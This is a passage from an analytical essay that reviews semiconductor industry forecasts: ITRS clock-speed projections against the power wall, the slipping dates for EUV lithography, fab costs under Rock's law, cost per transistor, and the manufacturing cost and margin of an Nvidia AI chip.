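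This was the first edition in which a power limit held down the clock forecast, but earlier editions had mentioned the problem. The 2001 ITRS chapter warned that by 2016 processors built with existing techniques would produce more than 20 times the heat their packages could remove. In 2003 the ITRS committee listed heat among its reasons against very deep pipelines. It also lowered the projected ratio to nearly four, but most of that improvement could have come from a more generous assumption about cooling. The limit assumed for the end of the roadmap rose from 50 W per square centimetre in the 2001 chapter to 200 in the 2003 chapter.

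Until 2007 the committee treated the excess as a "power management gap" for designers to close, and published clock speeds as though they would succeed. Kahng, who had led the design working group, later pointed out that no actual product can have such a gap. A processor that needs 20 times the power its package can handle will never go on sale.

By 2022, even the revised forecast was 1.3 doublings above the fastest desktop chips. A rough calculation in Kahng's lecture, which he labels as the 2007 model, would have done better. It doubles the number of cores (separate processors on one chip) each generation while keeping the chip's area and power constant. Switched capacitance rises by a factor of 1.15 and voltage falls by 5%, so at an unchanged clock, power would rise by 4% (1.15 × 0.95² = 1.04). Designers can remove that 4% by lowering the clock by 1 or 2% and the voltage with it, because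 power then falls with roughly the cube of the clock. The calculation therefore keeps clocks roughly flat, which is much closer to the 2.5% annual growth that followed than the 8% in the published table.

The committee made another cut in 2008, lowering its target for growth in transistor speed from 17% to 13% a year because, as Kahng reports, designers could not use the extra speed within their power limits. By the 2011 edition, the committee had cut its forecast for growth in processor clock speeds to 4% a year.

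### Were the clock figures only targets?

The committee could defend its clock figures as requirements rather than predictions, a distinction Kahng listed among the roadmap's unresolved tensions in 2002. Other working groups used the figures to decide what transistors, wiring and test equipment would have to do. A high figure can be sensible for that purpose, because equipment that is better than needed does less harm than equipment that is not ready.

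There are reasons to doubt this defence. The 2001 ITRS chapter argues for a limit on what circuits can achieve and then extends the historical growth rate up to that limit, as a forecaster would. The 2007 committee also acted like a forecaster when it cut the numbers partly because real clocks had slowed, though this was three years after the Pentium 4 had peaked. Chasing the high clock targets also made the heat problem worse. The 2001 chapter observes that roadmap authors had read past clock trends as requirements for transistor speed, which led them to specify leaky transistors with extremely thin insulating layers.

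Robert Dennard was more forgiving when someone who had compared the editions asked him by email whether the committee had failed to foresee the slowdown or had only set ambitious targets. He answered that he could not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts, and added that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game. He was right about the incentives, since a company that gave up on faster chips too early could lose its market. That risk justifies preparing for 28.8 GHz, but it does not make 28.8 GHz a reasonable forecast, particularly when the committee's own power estimate was 20 times the limit.

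### Intel's 10 GHz

Intel made the same mistake despite having the best information. In December 2000 it announced an experimental transistor with a 30 nm gate and said it would lead to 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. In June 2001 it announced a 20 nm version and spoke of chips approaching 20 GHz in about 2007, roughly three times the ITRS figure for that year.

Both announcements were about how fast a single transistor could switch, and Intel later mass-produced very small transistors. But these did not lead to processors as fast as the roadmaps expected. Intel knew that rising power density was a danger. In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then its chief technology officer, warned engineers that chips would approach the power density of a rocket nozzle by 2010 if existing trends continued. In October 2004 the company cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several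 cores.

### Throughput without faster clocks

The ITRS committee had foreseen this shift, projecting in its 2001 chapter that the number of cores per chip would double with each generation, starting at 130 nm. Making a single core more complex had become a poor use of transistors. According to Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, a new core design took two to three times the area of the old one and was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

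Adding cores also lets a chip do the same work at a lower clock and voltage, which saves power because dynamic power depends on the square of the voltage. Two cores at half the clock and half the voltage can match the total work of one core at full speed for a quarter of the dynamic power. Real voltages cannot fall that far, so Naffziger uses an example of two cores at 85% of the original voltage and clock. He says they deliver 1.7 times the performance of one core for the same power. That is slightly optimistic, because the formula gives 2 × 0.85³ = 1.23 times the power. To hold power constant, voltage and clock would have to drop to about 79% of their original values, which would give 1.6 times the performance.

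The gain from extra cores depends on how much of a program can run in parallel. If 10% of it has to run one step at a time, eight cores speed it up by 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8) = 4.7 times instead of the ideal eight. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, is why many ordinary programs didn't benefit much. Graphics and neural networks are limited far less because they consist mostly of large numbers of independent multiplications and additions.

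Later roadmaps expected nearly all performance growth to come from parallelism. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) models chips in network equipment with the number of cores growing by 40% a year and the clock by only 5%. The chapter projects a roughly thousandfold rise in performance over about 16 years, but it counts rising clocks twice, because its performance measure multiplies the number of cores by both the core clock and the clock of the chip's accelerators. Counting them once gives a factor of a little under 500.

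The boldest parallel forecast was for home electronics. According to Kahng, the 2007 ITRS projected that a single "consumer stationary" chip would reach 220 TFLOP/s by 2022. The ITRS chapter lists high-end gaming as the typical use of such chips, and Kahng's slides equate them with GPUs, so Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, is a reasonable test. Its chip has 16,384 small arithmetic units, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle at 2.52 GHz. That gives 16,384 × 2 × 2.52 billion operations per second, or 82.6 TFLOP/s at 32-bit precision, which is 1.4 doublings short of the forecast.

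Other comparisons give different answers. At 16-bit precision, the card's specialised matrix units reach 165 TFLOP/s when they keep running totals at 32 bits, which makes the forecast look slightly high, and 330 TFLOP/s when they keep them at 16 bits, which makes it look too low. The chip in Sony's PlayStation 5, a much cheaper product from 2020, reaches about 10 TFLOP/s at 32 bits.

On the 32-bit measure, the throughput forecast was still far more accurate than the clock forecast. Nvidia's fastest single-chip card of 2007 reached about 0.4 TFLOP/s, so reaching the forecast 220 TFLOP/s required about nine doublings, and the industry delivered nearly eight. Over the same 15 years, the committee expected 1.6 doublings in clock frequency, and the fastest chips achieved 0.3. Some of the throughput gain came from using more power. The RTX 4090 can draw 450 W, more than twice the 198 W limit for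 a high-performance processor in the 2007 tables.

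## Why did EUV lithography keep slipping?

Lithography prints a circuit's pattern onto a wafer. Light picks up the pattern from a mask, and lenses or mirrors project a reduced image onto a light-sensitive film called resist. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, while the tools before it used 193 nm. In the late 1990s, developers aimed to have an EUV tool ready for factories in 2004, but volume production began only in 2019. Transistor density kept rising during the delay because engineers found ways to print finer patterns with 193 nm light, at a higher cost.

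### Why chipmakers wanted a shorter wavelength

The smallest half-pitch that a tool can print in one exposure is given by the Rayleigh equation, which appears in ITRS's *Lithography* (2005):

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. With water between the lens and the wafer, 193 nm tools reach an NA of 1.35, so their limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 36 nm. An EUV tool with an NA of only 0.33 has a limit of 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 10 nm.

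EUV lithography is difficult because nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The light has to travel through a vacuum, with mirrors in place of lenses, and the mask has to be a mirror too. *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022) describes how the light is made: a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, each of them twice, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Each mirror has alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum and reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 5.8% is left after eight mirrors (0.7^8).

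### Forecasts that stayed six years ahead

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) recounts that the industry roadmap in the mid-1990s called for a new kind of lithography by 2005. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. That year Intel led the creation of a consortium, EUV LLC, which aimed to have a factory-ready tool "on the floor in 2004". Jos Benschop, who started the EUV programme at the Dutch toolmaker ASML in 1997, once forecast volume production in 2006. In 2019 he held up a phone with an EUV-made chip and admitted that his forecast had been 13 years too early.

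The best-known list of later dates comes from Paul McLellan, who wrote about EUV for SemiWiki in about 2014. The table compares his dates with those in the ITRS lithography chapters, which gave an earliest date and a more likely one. For 2001, the more likely date is the year the committee expected 193 nm and 157 nm light to become inadequate. The 2006 ITRS dates come from Laser Focus World's *Laser-produced plasma presents most viable route to EUV lithography* (2007).

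| Forecast made in | McLellan's account | ITRS, earliest | ITRS, more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | | 2007 | 2010 |
| 2003 | 2009 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 2005 | 2011 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 2006 | 2013 | 2011 (flash memory) | 2013 |
| 2007 | | 2013 | 2016 |
| 2009 | | 2013 | 2016 |
| About 2014 | 2015 | | |

In McLellan's first three forecasts, EUV was six, six and seven years away, but it actually took 16, 14 and 13 years to arrive. In the three years from 2003 to 2006, the expected date moved back four years, so anyone who extrapolated the slippage would have concluded that EUV would never arrive.

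In 2003, Trybula, of International SEMATECH, also forecast 2009, while Intel planned pilot production in 2007 or 2008, according to Halfhill (2003). The ITRS committee was more cautious, but the dates it considered more likely were still nine years too early in 2001, six years too early from 2003 to 2006, and three years too early in 2007 and 2009. Those dates slipped by about a year per year, from 2010 in the 2001 edition to 2016 in the 2007 edition.

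The ITRS dates for EUV moved largely because they depended on when the existing method would reach its limit. The 2001 committee thought that optical lithography (everything short of EUV) could not print a 45 nm half-pitch, which it scheduled for 2010. In 2003 it moved that limit to 32 nm, due in 2013, and the date for EUV moved with it. ITRS's *Lithography* (2007) ranked a way of printing 32 nm with 193 nm light ahead of EUV, and favoured EUV only at 22 nm, due in 2016. These dates were estimates of when the industry would need EUV, and were little independent evidence of when it would work.

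One later forecast was only a year early. In *ITRS lithography roadmap*, Neisser and Wurm (2012) expected pilot production at a 22 nm half-pitch and volume production at 16 nm, which the roadmap then dated to about 2018. Some shorter-range forecasts were worse. In October 2013, ASML expected to ship 25 to 30 EUV tools in 2015 and twice as many in later years, according to *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013). At that pace it would have shipped its hundredth tool in 2017, but it didn't do so until December 2020.

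### Too little light

The main obstacle was the power of the light source. A weak source takes longer to expose each wafer, which spreads the tool's price over fewer wafers. In the early 2000s, developers thought economical production required 120 wafers an hour and a 115 W source, according to *High-power sources for EUV lithography*. By 2009 the ITRS committee wanted more than 180 W. By 2013 chipmakers wanted 125 wafers an hour from a 250 W source.

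The target speed had hardly changed, but the light needed for each wafer had doubled, from 115 × 3,600 / 120 = 3,450 joules to 250 × 3,600 / 125 = 7,200 joules. Resists probably account for much of the increase. ITRS's *Lithography* (2003) assumed that an EUV resist would need 2 to 15 millijoules of light per square centimetre. In 2012 Neisser and Wurm reported 10 to 20 for line patterns and 30 to 70 for contact holes, the small openings through which wires reach the transistors.

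The light sources were also far behind the original target. ASML could reliably deliver 55 W in October 2013, and McLellan cited 80 W as the best value a few months later. ASML reached 250 W in 2017. Danny Brown, who leads the company's source research, told Hofman that early successes had made the team think the job might be easier than expected.

Low source power made each exposure more expensive because the tool processed fewer wafers an hour. VerWey puts the price of a pre-production EUV tool at $120 million in 2010, up from the $15–20 million that suppliers had quoted in 2001. If a $120 million tool runs without a break for five years at 125 wafers an hour, its price adds roughly $22 to each exposure. At 70 wafers an hour, ASML's target for late 2014 with a 125 W source, it adds $39. If speed is proportional to power, a 55 W source allows about 31 wafers an hour, which adds $88. The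 actual amounts would be higher because tools stop for maintenance, which early EUV sources needed often.

### Masks, pellicles and resists

EUV needed masks with fewer defects as well as a brighter source. An EUV mask is a stack of thin reflecting layers, and a bump only 3 nm high underneath them can ruin the image. Light reflected from the bump travels about 6 nm (nearly half a wavelength) less than light reflected from the surface around it, so the two partly cancel. ITRS's *Lithography* (2009) notes that the industry did not yet have the equipment to find such small defects. Three years later, according to Neisser and Wurm, masks for logic chips still needed 50 to 100 times fewer defects.

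Masks also need protection from dust. On older masks, a transparent film called a pellicle holds dust far enough from the pattern that the dust stays out of focus. For EUV, nobody had a film that let enough light through, and the ITRS chapters from 2001 to 2009 list no known solution. McLellan thought people underestimated this problem because they were concentrating so much on the light source. Several companies now supply EUV pellicles.

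Resist makers had to trade off high sensitivity, fine resolution and smooth edges against one another. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, random variation in where they land leaves rough lines and missing holes. A larger dose reduces this variation but slows the tool unless the source gets brighter, so developers could not solve the source and resist problems separately.

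Benschop told Hofman that after EUV's launch, chipmakers needed one or two generations to mature it before they could sell chips made with it.

### The light that the industry skipped

Lithography using 157 nm light was supposed to come between 193 nm and EUV. ITRS's *Lithography* (2001) listed it as the leading option for the 65 nm half-pitch in 2007, and Trybula gave the same year for its first use in production. The tools needed lenses made of calcium fluoride, which was scarce and often of poor quality, as well as new resists and a new pellicle.

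Immersion lithography removed the reason for building 157 nm tools. Engineers put water between the lens and the wafer, which shortens 193 nm light to 193 / 1.44 = 134 nm, less than the wavelength of 157 nm light in air. A 157 nm tool without liquid could have reached an NA of about 0.93 and a half-pitch of 42 nm, compared with 36 nm for 193 nm immersion. Researchers could not find a suitable liquid for 157 nm immersion. *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* (Berniker, 2003) reports that Intel decided in May 2003 to skip 157 nm, into which ASML, Nikon and others had put billions of dollars. The 2005 ITRS no longer forecast any use of 157 nm lithography.

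Unlike the EUV forecasts, the forecast for 157 nm therefore failed because a cheaper substitute, immersion, made the technology unnecessary before it was ready. While immersion was still a candidate, IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* gave 2009 as the date for EUV but warned that adopting immersion might delay EUV until 2012. VerWey likewise finds that the success of the older wavelength made EUV research less urgent.

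### Printing the same layer twice

Immersion alone could not go below 36 nm, so chipmakers turned to multiple patterning, which builds one dense layer from several sparser patterns. In one version, they print and etch every second line, then print and etch the lines in between with another mask. In another, they print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each line and remove the line itself, which leaves two lines of coating for each line printed.

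Chipmakers kept increasing density without EUV. Neisser and Wurm report that a 32 nm half-pitch was already in production in 2012, although the 2001 roadmap had scheduled it for 2013. McLellan reported that by about 2014 chipmakers could print a half-pitch of about 40 nm in one exposure and 25 nm with double patterning. He saw no technical barrier to going much smaller with four or even eight passes, but the cost would rise.

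The 2009 ITRS chapter estimates that double patterning costs about twice as much as a single exposure. The second mask has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres, and long lines need further exposures to cut them to shape. An ASML estimate cited by VerWey puts a chip at the "7 nm" node at 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV. On those numbers, EUV saves money if each of its steps costs less than 3.8 times as much as an older one.

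According to the 2005 ITRS chapter, lithography accounts for 30–40% of the cost of making a chip. As a rough estimate, if double patterning doubled the cost of every lithography step and left other costs unchanged, a wafer would cost 30–40% more. If the wafer also held twice as many transistors, the cost per transistor would fall by 30–35% instead of 50%. The actual added cost was smaller because only the densest layers needed double patterning, but it grew when chipmakers moved to three or four passes.

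Multiple patterning also let chipmakers put off the decision on EUV. In 2013 ASML's main customers were due to choose between the two for the "10 nm" node. They gave themselves another six to nine months, started development with immersion lithography and kept open the option of adding EUV to individual layers later. This was sensible for each of them, but it meant that EUV had to beat a working method on cost before anyone would rely on it.

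### How the sceptics did

EUV had critics from the start. In 1986 researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed the idea to the US government, and reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. Manufacturers were making features that small by about 2004. VerWey reports that in 2005 several researchers called EUV "headed for failure", and a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer with it for profit. McLellan concluded in about 2014 that it would "never work economically".

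Skeptics were wrong that EUV would never work commercially. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products with EUV-made chips in 2019, and by the end of 2021 customers had 127 of ASML's latest EUV machines. Companies would hardly have bought that many as an experiment, so they probably expected to make money with them.

The sceptics predicted EUV's timing better than the industry did. A 2005 forecast that EUV was more than ten years away would have been more accurate than every date in the table from that year. McLellan was also right to doubt 2015. But the critics wrongly treated the then-current source power and defect counts as permanent, even though Intel, Samsung and TSMC had agreed in 2012 to put billions of dollars into ASML and its EUV research. McLellan did acknowledge real progress, however.

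### Is High-NA EUV repeating the pattern?

ASML's next generation of tools, called High-NA, uses the same light but raises the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55. This lowers the single-exposure limit from 10 nm to 6 nm. It also makes focusing harder. The depth over which the image stays sharp is roughly proportional to 1/NA², so it shrinks to about (0.33/0.55)² = 36% of its previous value. Resist films have to be thinner to fit within that depth, and thinner films absorb fewer photons.

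In 2022 ASML expected to ship the first High-NA tools at the end of 2023 and to see them in volume production in 2025. Intel installed the first commercial system in 2024. ASML (2026) announced in September that Intel was using High-NA in volume production for selected layers of some Panther Lake processors, which are made on Intel's 18A node. The forecast was off by about a year at most, far less than the early EUV forecasts. High-NA had an easier start because it inherited a working light source, and ASML made its forecast only three years ahead.

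The scale of this production is unclear from the announcement. The figure of more than one million wafers includes those used for testing and research. ASML and Intel also both have an interest in presenting the tools as ready.

Intel's plan to use High-NA more widely has slipped. The company had intended to introduce it with the 14A node in about 2026. By April 2025, it planned early "risk" production in 2027 and high-volume production in 2028 (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel confirms high-NA EUV deployment for 14A node*). The delay is one year if the 2026 date referred to risk production and two if it referred to high volume. Intel used the tools on 18A, an earlier node than planned, so the date of 14A is a poor measure of when High-NA arrived.

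High-NA EUV again faces competition from an older method, multiple patterning. TSMC has ruled out High-NA for A14, its rival to Intel's 14A, and is using multiple patterning with its existing EUV tools instead. Both processes are due in volume in 2028. IRDS (2020) had already described combining EUV with double patterning as a question of cost, not feasibility. Intel is hedging by letting customers choose ordinary EUV for 14A without changing their designs.

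*ASML High-NA EUV is Not Ready for High-Volume Production* (Nenni, 2026) argues that High-NA tools, at $350–400 million each, do not bring enough benefit at this node to justify their cost and risk. It adds that logic production may never use High-NA in the form originally planned. Intel's use of High-NA on a few layers weakens the claim that the technology is not ready, but does not settle whether it is worth the price. TSMC's decision matters more than Intel's date for how soon High-NA could affect the cost of computing, given TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking.

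## Do rising factory costs slow the fall in computing prices?

Chip factories, or fabs, have become so expensive partly because some lithography tools cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Under Rock's law, the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years, or grows about 19% a year. Rising fab costs slow the fall in cost per transistor, but they have rarely stopped it, because new fabs have made so many more transistors. Fab costs matter even less to the price of an AI chip, because most of that price is the vendor's margin.

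### Rock's law and its record

Gordon Moore credited the rule to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Sources differ on which cost doubles. Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, applies the rule to the cost of semiconductor tools, while IET's *The price of independence* applies it to the cost of fitting out a whole fab and reports that Rock saw this cost rise from $12,000 in the late 1960s to $12 million in the late 1990s. Those figures imply a doubling every three years, not four, and $12 million is far too little for a fab of the late 1990s, so they probably describe a single tool.

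Better figures for whole plants start with a 2003 trade-press headline, reproduced in Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*, that put a leading-edge fab at $4 billion. The later figures below include a 2013 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, in *Moore's law*, and a 2026 estimate by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*.

| Year | Plant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
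| 2003 | Leading-edge fab | $4 billion |
| 2010 | Toshiba flash memory fab, 240,000 wafers a month | $8.5 billion |
| 2013 | Fab for nodes below 20 nm (McKinsey forecast) | $10 billion or more |
| 2020 | TSMC's Fab 18 | About $17 billion |
| 2026 | 50,000 wafers a month at "2 nm" (Creative Strategies estimate) | $28–30 billion |

Rock's law, which says the cost of a fab doubles every four years, fits this record badly. Starting from $4 billion in 2003, it gives about $215 billion for 2026, seven times the estimate in the table. The table's estimate implies growth of about 9% a year, or a doubling every eight years. McKinsey put growth from 2001 to 2014 higher, at about 13% a year, but even at that rate costs take 5.7 years to double. Simon-Kucher, a pricing consultancy, puts an advanced fab at only $15–20 billion, which would make the growth slower still.

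Some of the growth in fab costs came from building bigger plants. *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat* (Hutcheson, 2010) called ever-rising fab costs a myth, after someone at a chip conference predicted that fabs would soon cost $100 billion. Hutcheson, whose firm sold market data to the industry, pointed out that Toshiba's $8.5 billion in fab costs came to $3.5 billion per 100,000 wafers a month, the standard size for a memory fab. Depreciation per wafer had been flat for 20 years. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) had similarly argued that the economics behind more expensive fabs had helped cost per transistor to fall.

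Hutcheson was right about the $100 billion fab, but cost per wafer rose instead of staying flat. Creative Strategies estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at TSMC's "5 nm" node and $28–30 billion at "2 nm". Both figures are for the same capacity, so the increase of roughly 80% is a rise in cost per wafer. One cause is that chipmakers once reused 60–70% of their equipment at the next node, but can reuse much less now that the transistor's shape and the chip's power wiring have changed.

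### From plant cost to cost per transistor

To get from the price of a plant to the price of a transistor, divide the plant's cost by the wafers it makes over its life, add the other costs of each wafer, and divide by the number of working transistors on it:

cost per transistor = (plant cost / lifetime wafers + other costs per wafer) / (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die)

A die is one chip's piece of the wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical plant that makes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, or 3 million wafers. Each wafer holds 600 dies, and the yield is 80%.

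| | Old node | New node, density doubles | New node, density rises 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant cost | $9 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Plant cost per wafer | $3,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Other costs per wafer | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Working dies per wafer | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Transistors per die | 5 billion | 10 billion | 7 billion |
| Cost per billion transistors | $2.50 | $1.88 | $2.68 |

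Doubling the plant's cost raises the cost of a wafer by 50%. If density doubles, a transistor still gets 25% cheaper, but if density rises by only 40%, it gets 7% more expensive. Yield matters as much as density. If yield fell from 80% to 70% in the last column, the cost would be $3.06.

Flamm (2018) explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* that each new node made a square centimetre of silicon more expensive to process, but for decades chipmakers offset the increase by periodically moving to larger wafers. With processing costs roughly constant and density doubling every three years, cost per transistor fell by 21% a year. In the 1990s, chipmakers began introducing new nodes every two years, for which the same calculation gives an annual fall of almost 30%.

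Chipmakers last moved to larger wafers in about 2002, when they adopted 300 mm wafers. In 2005 Intel expected to use 450 mm wafers at its 22 nm node, but that node arrived in 2012 still using 300 mm wafers. Figures Intel showed investors in 2015 give an idea of what staying at 300 mm cost. From 2002 to 2014, processing a given area of silicon became 2.5 times as expensive, but the area per transistor shrank to about 4% of its former size. Cost per transistor therefore fell by 89%, or about 17% a year.

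Intel had an interest in impressing its shareholders. Flamm, who read the values off a published graph, was puzzled that the area per transistor shrank by exactly 38% at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than factory data.

### The forecasts that costs would stop falling at 28 nm

From about 2012, many in the industry thought that 28 nm would be the last node to make transistors cheaper. McKinsey expected the decline in cost per transistor to flatten below 28 nm, and estimated that moving from 32 to 22 nm had raised fabrication costs by about 40%, largely because of lithography. But if density doubled, a 40% increase would still leave each transistor 30% cheaper. For the decline to flatten, density would have to rise more slowly or costs would have to rise more at later nodes.

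McKinsey thought EUV lithography by 2015 and 450 mm wafers by 2018 could offset rising factory costs. EUV reached volume production four years late because its light sources were too weak, and chipmakers still use 300 mm wafers.

Companies that design chips and pay others to make them soon reported the problem McKinsey had described. According to Flamm, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained publicly that manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or not at all. All four were customers negotiating over prices, so their complaints prove little, but Nvidia and AMD also acted on them by skipping the 20 nm node and staying at 28 nm for graphics chips from 2011 to 2016. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. This is stronger evidence, because Samsung was trying to sell 14 nm chips at the time.

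Intel's figures, by contrast, show a 39% fall between 22 and 14 nm. Part of the disagreement arose because Intel was describing the cost of processing silicon, while its rivals' customers also had to pay for designing each chip and making its masks. A Gartner estimate cited by Flamm puts the cost of designing an advanced chip at under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A $270 million design adds $2.70 per chip if 100 million phone chips are made, but $270 per chip if only a million are. Charts of cost per transistor often omit design costs. The model in SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020), for example, assumes a new plant making 35,000 wafers a month and leaves out design, masks and yield.

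Later wafer prices contradict the forecast if it is read as a prediction for the whole decade. The wafer prices and densities in *Defying Moore* imply that the same amount of arithmetic hardware cost 61% less at 3 nm than at 12 nm, assuming equal yield. Costs stopped falling for many buyers at 20 nm and perhaps 14 nm, then began to fall again.

The fall in cost per transistor may now be pausing again. Creative Strategies argues that, for AI chips, the industry should stop assuming that each shrink lowers cost per transistor. A rough check supports this for the newest node. If the 80% rise in capacity cost from "5 nm" to "2 nm" came in two equal steps, each step added about 35%. If plant costs are half the cost of a wafer, as in the invented example, each step made the wafer about 17% more expensive. TSMC's "2 nm" process is only a little over 15% denser than its "3 nm" process, so a transistor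 would cost about the same on both.

### Can plant costs outgrow the economy?

Some critics of compute-based AI timelines argue that anyone who extrapolates Moore's law must also extrapolate Rock's law, under which the cost of a fab doubles every four years. If the world economy doubles every 25 years, a single fab will eventually cost more than the world produces in a year. TSMC's Fab 18 cost about 0.02% of world output in 2020 (roughly $85 trillion). At these growth rates, a fab would cost a full year's world output by about 2080.

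The slowdown would come much earlier, because nobody can spend close to the economy's entire output on fabs. For plant costs to stay a constant share of output, their growth would have to slow about sixfold. If better hardware came entirely from more expensive plants, the doubling time for price-performance would then lengthen from 3.5 years to about 22.

The principle is sound, but the dates assume a growth rate that fab costs have not sustained. The calculation also includes inflation in fab costs but not in economic growth. If world output grows by 5% a year including inflation, a single fab would cost 1% of world output in about 2051 if fab costs follow Rock's law, in about 2073 if they grow at McKinsey's 13% a year, and in about 2125 if they grow at the 9% seen since 2003. Only the first date is early enough to matter much for forecasts of the next few decades.

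Total spending is a better guide than the price of one plant, since a more expensive plant may replace several older ones. According to McKinsey's *Ramping up at warp speed*, the research firm Gartner put industry spending on new and upgraded fabs at $66 billion in 2015 and expected at most $75 billion in 2018. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* expects roughly $1 trillion of investment in chips through 2030. Over five years that is about $200 billion a year, or nearly 0.2% of world output. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, but spending has clearly risen faster than the economy and could keep doing so for some time.

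The industry has also coped by having fewer companies build leading-edge plants. Contract manufacturers keep their expensive equipment busy by pooling orders from many designers. This consolidation cannot continue indefinitely, because TSMC already makes most of the world's advanced chips and, according to Conversable Economist, typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on capital investment. Smaller plants would not solve the problem either, since a plant with half the output costs more than half as much.

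### What the buyer of an AI chip pays for

A common reply to the critics is that AI hardware sells for far more than it costs to make, so prices could fall even if factories become more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the most detailed public estimate in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The table compares Epoch's estimates with a price of $35,000, the middle of the $30,000–40,000 range Epoch reports.

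| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies, made by TSMC | $900 | 3% |
| Memory | $2,900 | 8% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packaging | $1,000 | 3% |
| Other components | $500 | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | 82% |

Packaging joins the logic dies and memory into one module. When it fails, the parts inside are lost, and Epoch AI estimates this loss at $420 to $1,700. The cost of the logic dies follows from Epoch's assumed wafer price of $17,000 and yield of about 60%. Roughly 65 dies of 800 mm² fit on a 300 mm wafer, and about 39 of them work, so each working die costs about $436. A B200 uses two, so its logic dies cost about $870.

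Nvidia's margin on the B200 also has to cover research, software and sales, so not all of it is profit. Its margin is lower on the servers and racks in which it sells most of these chips, and is about 73% across the company. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, put the margin on the earlier H100 at over 85%, so the B200's is not unusual.

If TSMC doubled its wafer price, a B200 would cost about $1,100 more to make, including the extra loss in packaging. The B200's price would rise by 3% if Nvidia passed on only that amount, or by 18% (about $6,200) if it kept the same percentage margin. The effect of more expensive fabs on the price of computing therefore depends heavily on how much competition Nvidia faces.

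Competition could also lower prices without any technical progress. At a 50% margin, the B200 would sell for $12,800, and a dollar would buy 2.7 times as much computation. That gain equals almost three years of progress if price-performance doubles every two years, but it can happen only once. A forecaster who fits a trend through a period of falling margins will overestimate the progress that follows, and rising margins have the opposite effect.

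AI chips have become more expensive, but so far buyers have kept getting more performance for their money. According to Epoch AI, the price of Nvidia's flagship AI chips rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, yet the chips became more cost-effective. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI found in August 2026 that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold had grown by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation.

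The other reply to the critics is that AI has brought new demand, which spreads the fixed costs of designs and plants over more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* shows that spending on components for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. But about $20 billion of that $30 billion increase went on memory. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up only 13–14% of component costs, or about $7 billion in 2025. At $17,000 a wafer, that buys around 34,000 wafers a month, less than the output of one plant that makes 50,000 a month. Extra demand also stops lowering the plant cost per wafer once existing plants are full, because chipmakers then have to build more plants.

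Memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, although Digital Today reports that Epoch's full uncertainty range for the later figure is 54–73%. Memory makers also need expensive fabs, and their prices include their own profit margins. An AI chip forecast based only on the cost of logic transistors therefore leaves out the largest manufacturing cost.

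## Why has no new device replaced silicon transistors on schedule?

Expensive factories would matter less if another device could do the same work more cheaply than the silicon transistor. The industry roadmap had a chapter on such devices, and the committee behind it was mostly sceptical. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2009) reports that the previous three editions had identified nothing with a high potential to displace, in the 2020s, CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all processors. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2011) forecast that CMOS would remain the main basis for chips for another decade. Both judgements have held so far, while most of the forecasts that failed named a device and a date.

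### What a successor has to beat

In 2011 the committee scored each device from 1 to 3 on eight criteria: room to shrink, speed, energy efficiency, gain (the ability of one switch to drive several others), reliability, operating temperature, compatibility with existing factories, and compatibility with existing circuit design. The best candidates scored between 17.9 and 18.9 out of 24. The committee called anything above 16 slightly better than silicon, but by its own rules silicon would score 19, with 2 on each of the first five criteria and 3 on each of the last three.

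Energy and speed are hard to improve together. A benchmarking programme described in the 2011 chapter compared 16 proposed switches, most of them only simulated, with projected 15 nm CMOS. The typical switch used less energy and area than CMOS but was slower. IRDS's *Beyond CMOS* (2023) gives a later comparison, with projected 5 nm CMOS. Tunnel transistors had a limited advantage in a simple arithmetic circuit, while most of the other devices were worse in energy, delay or both.

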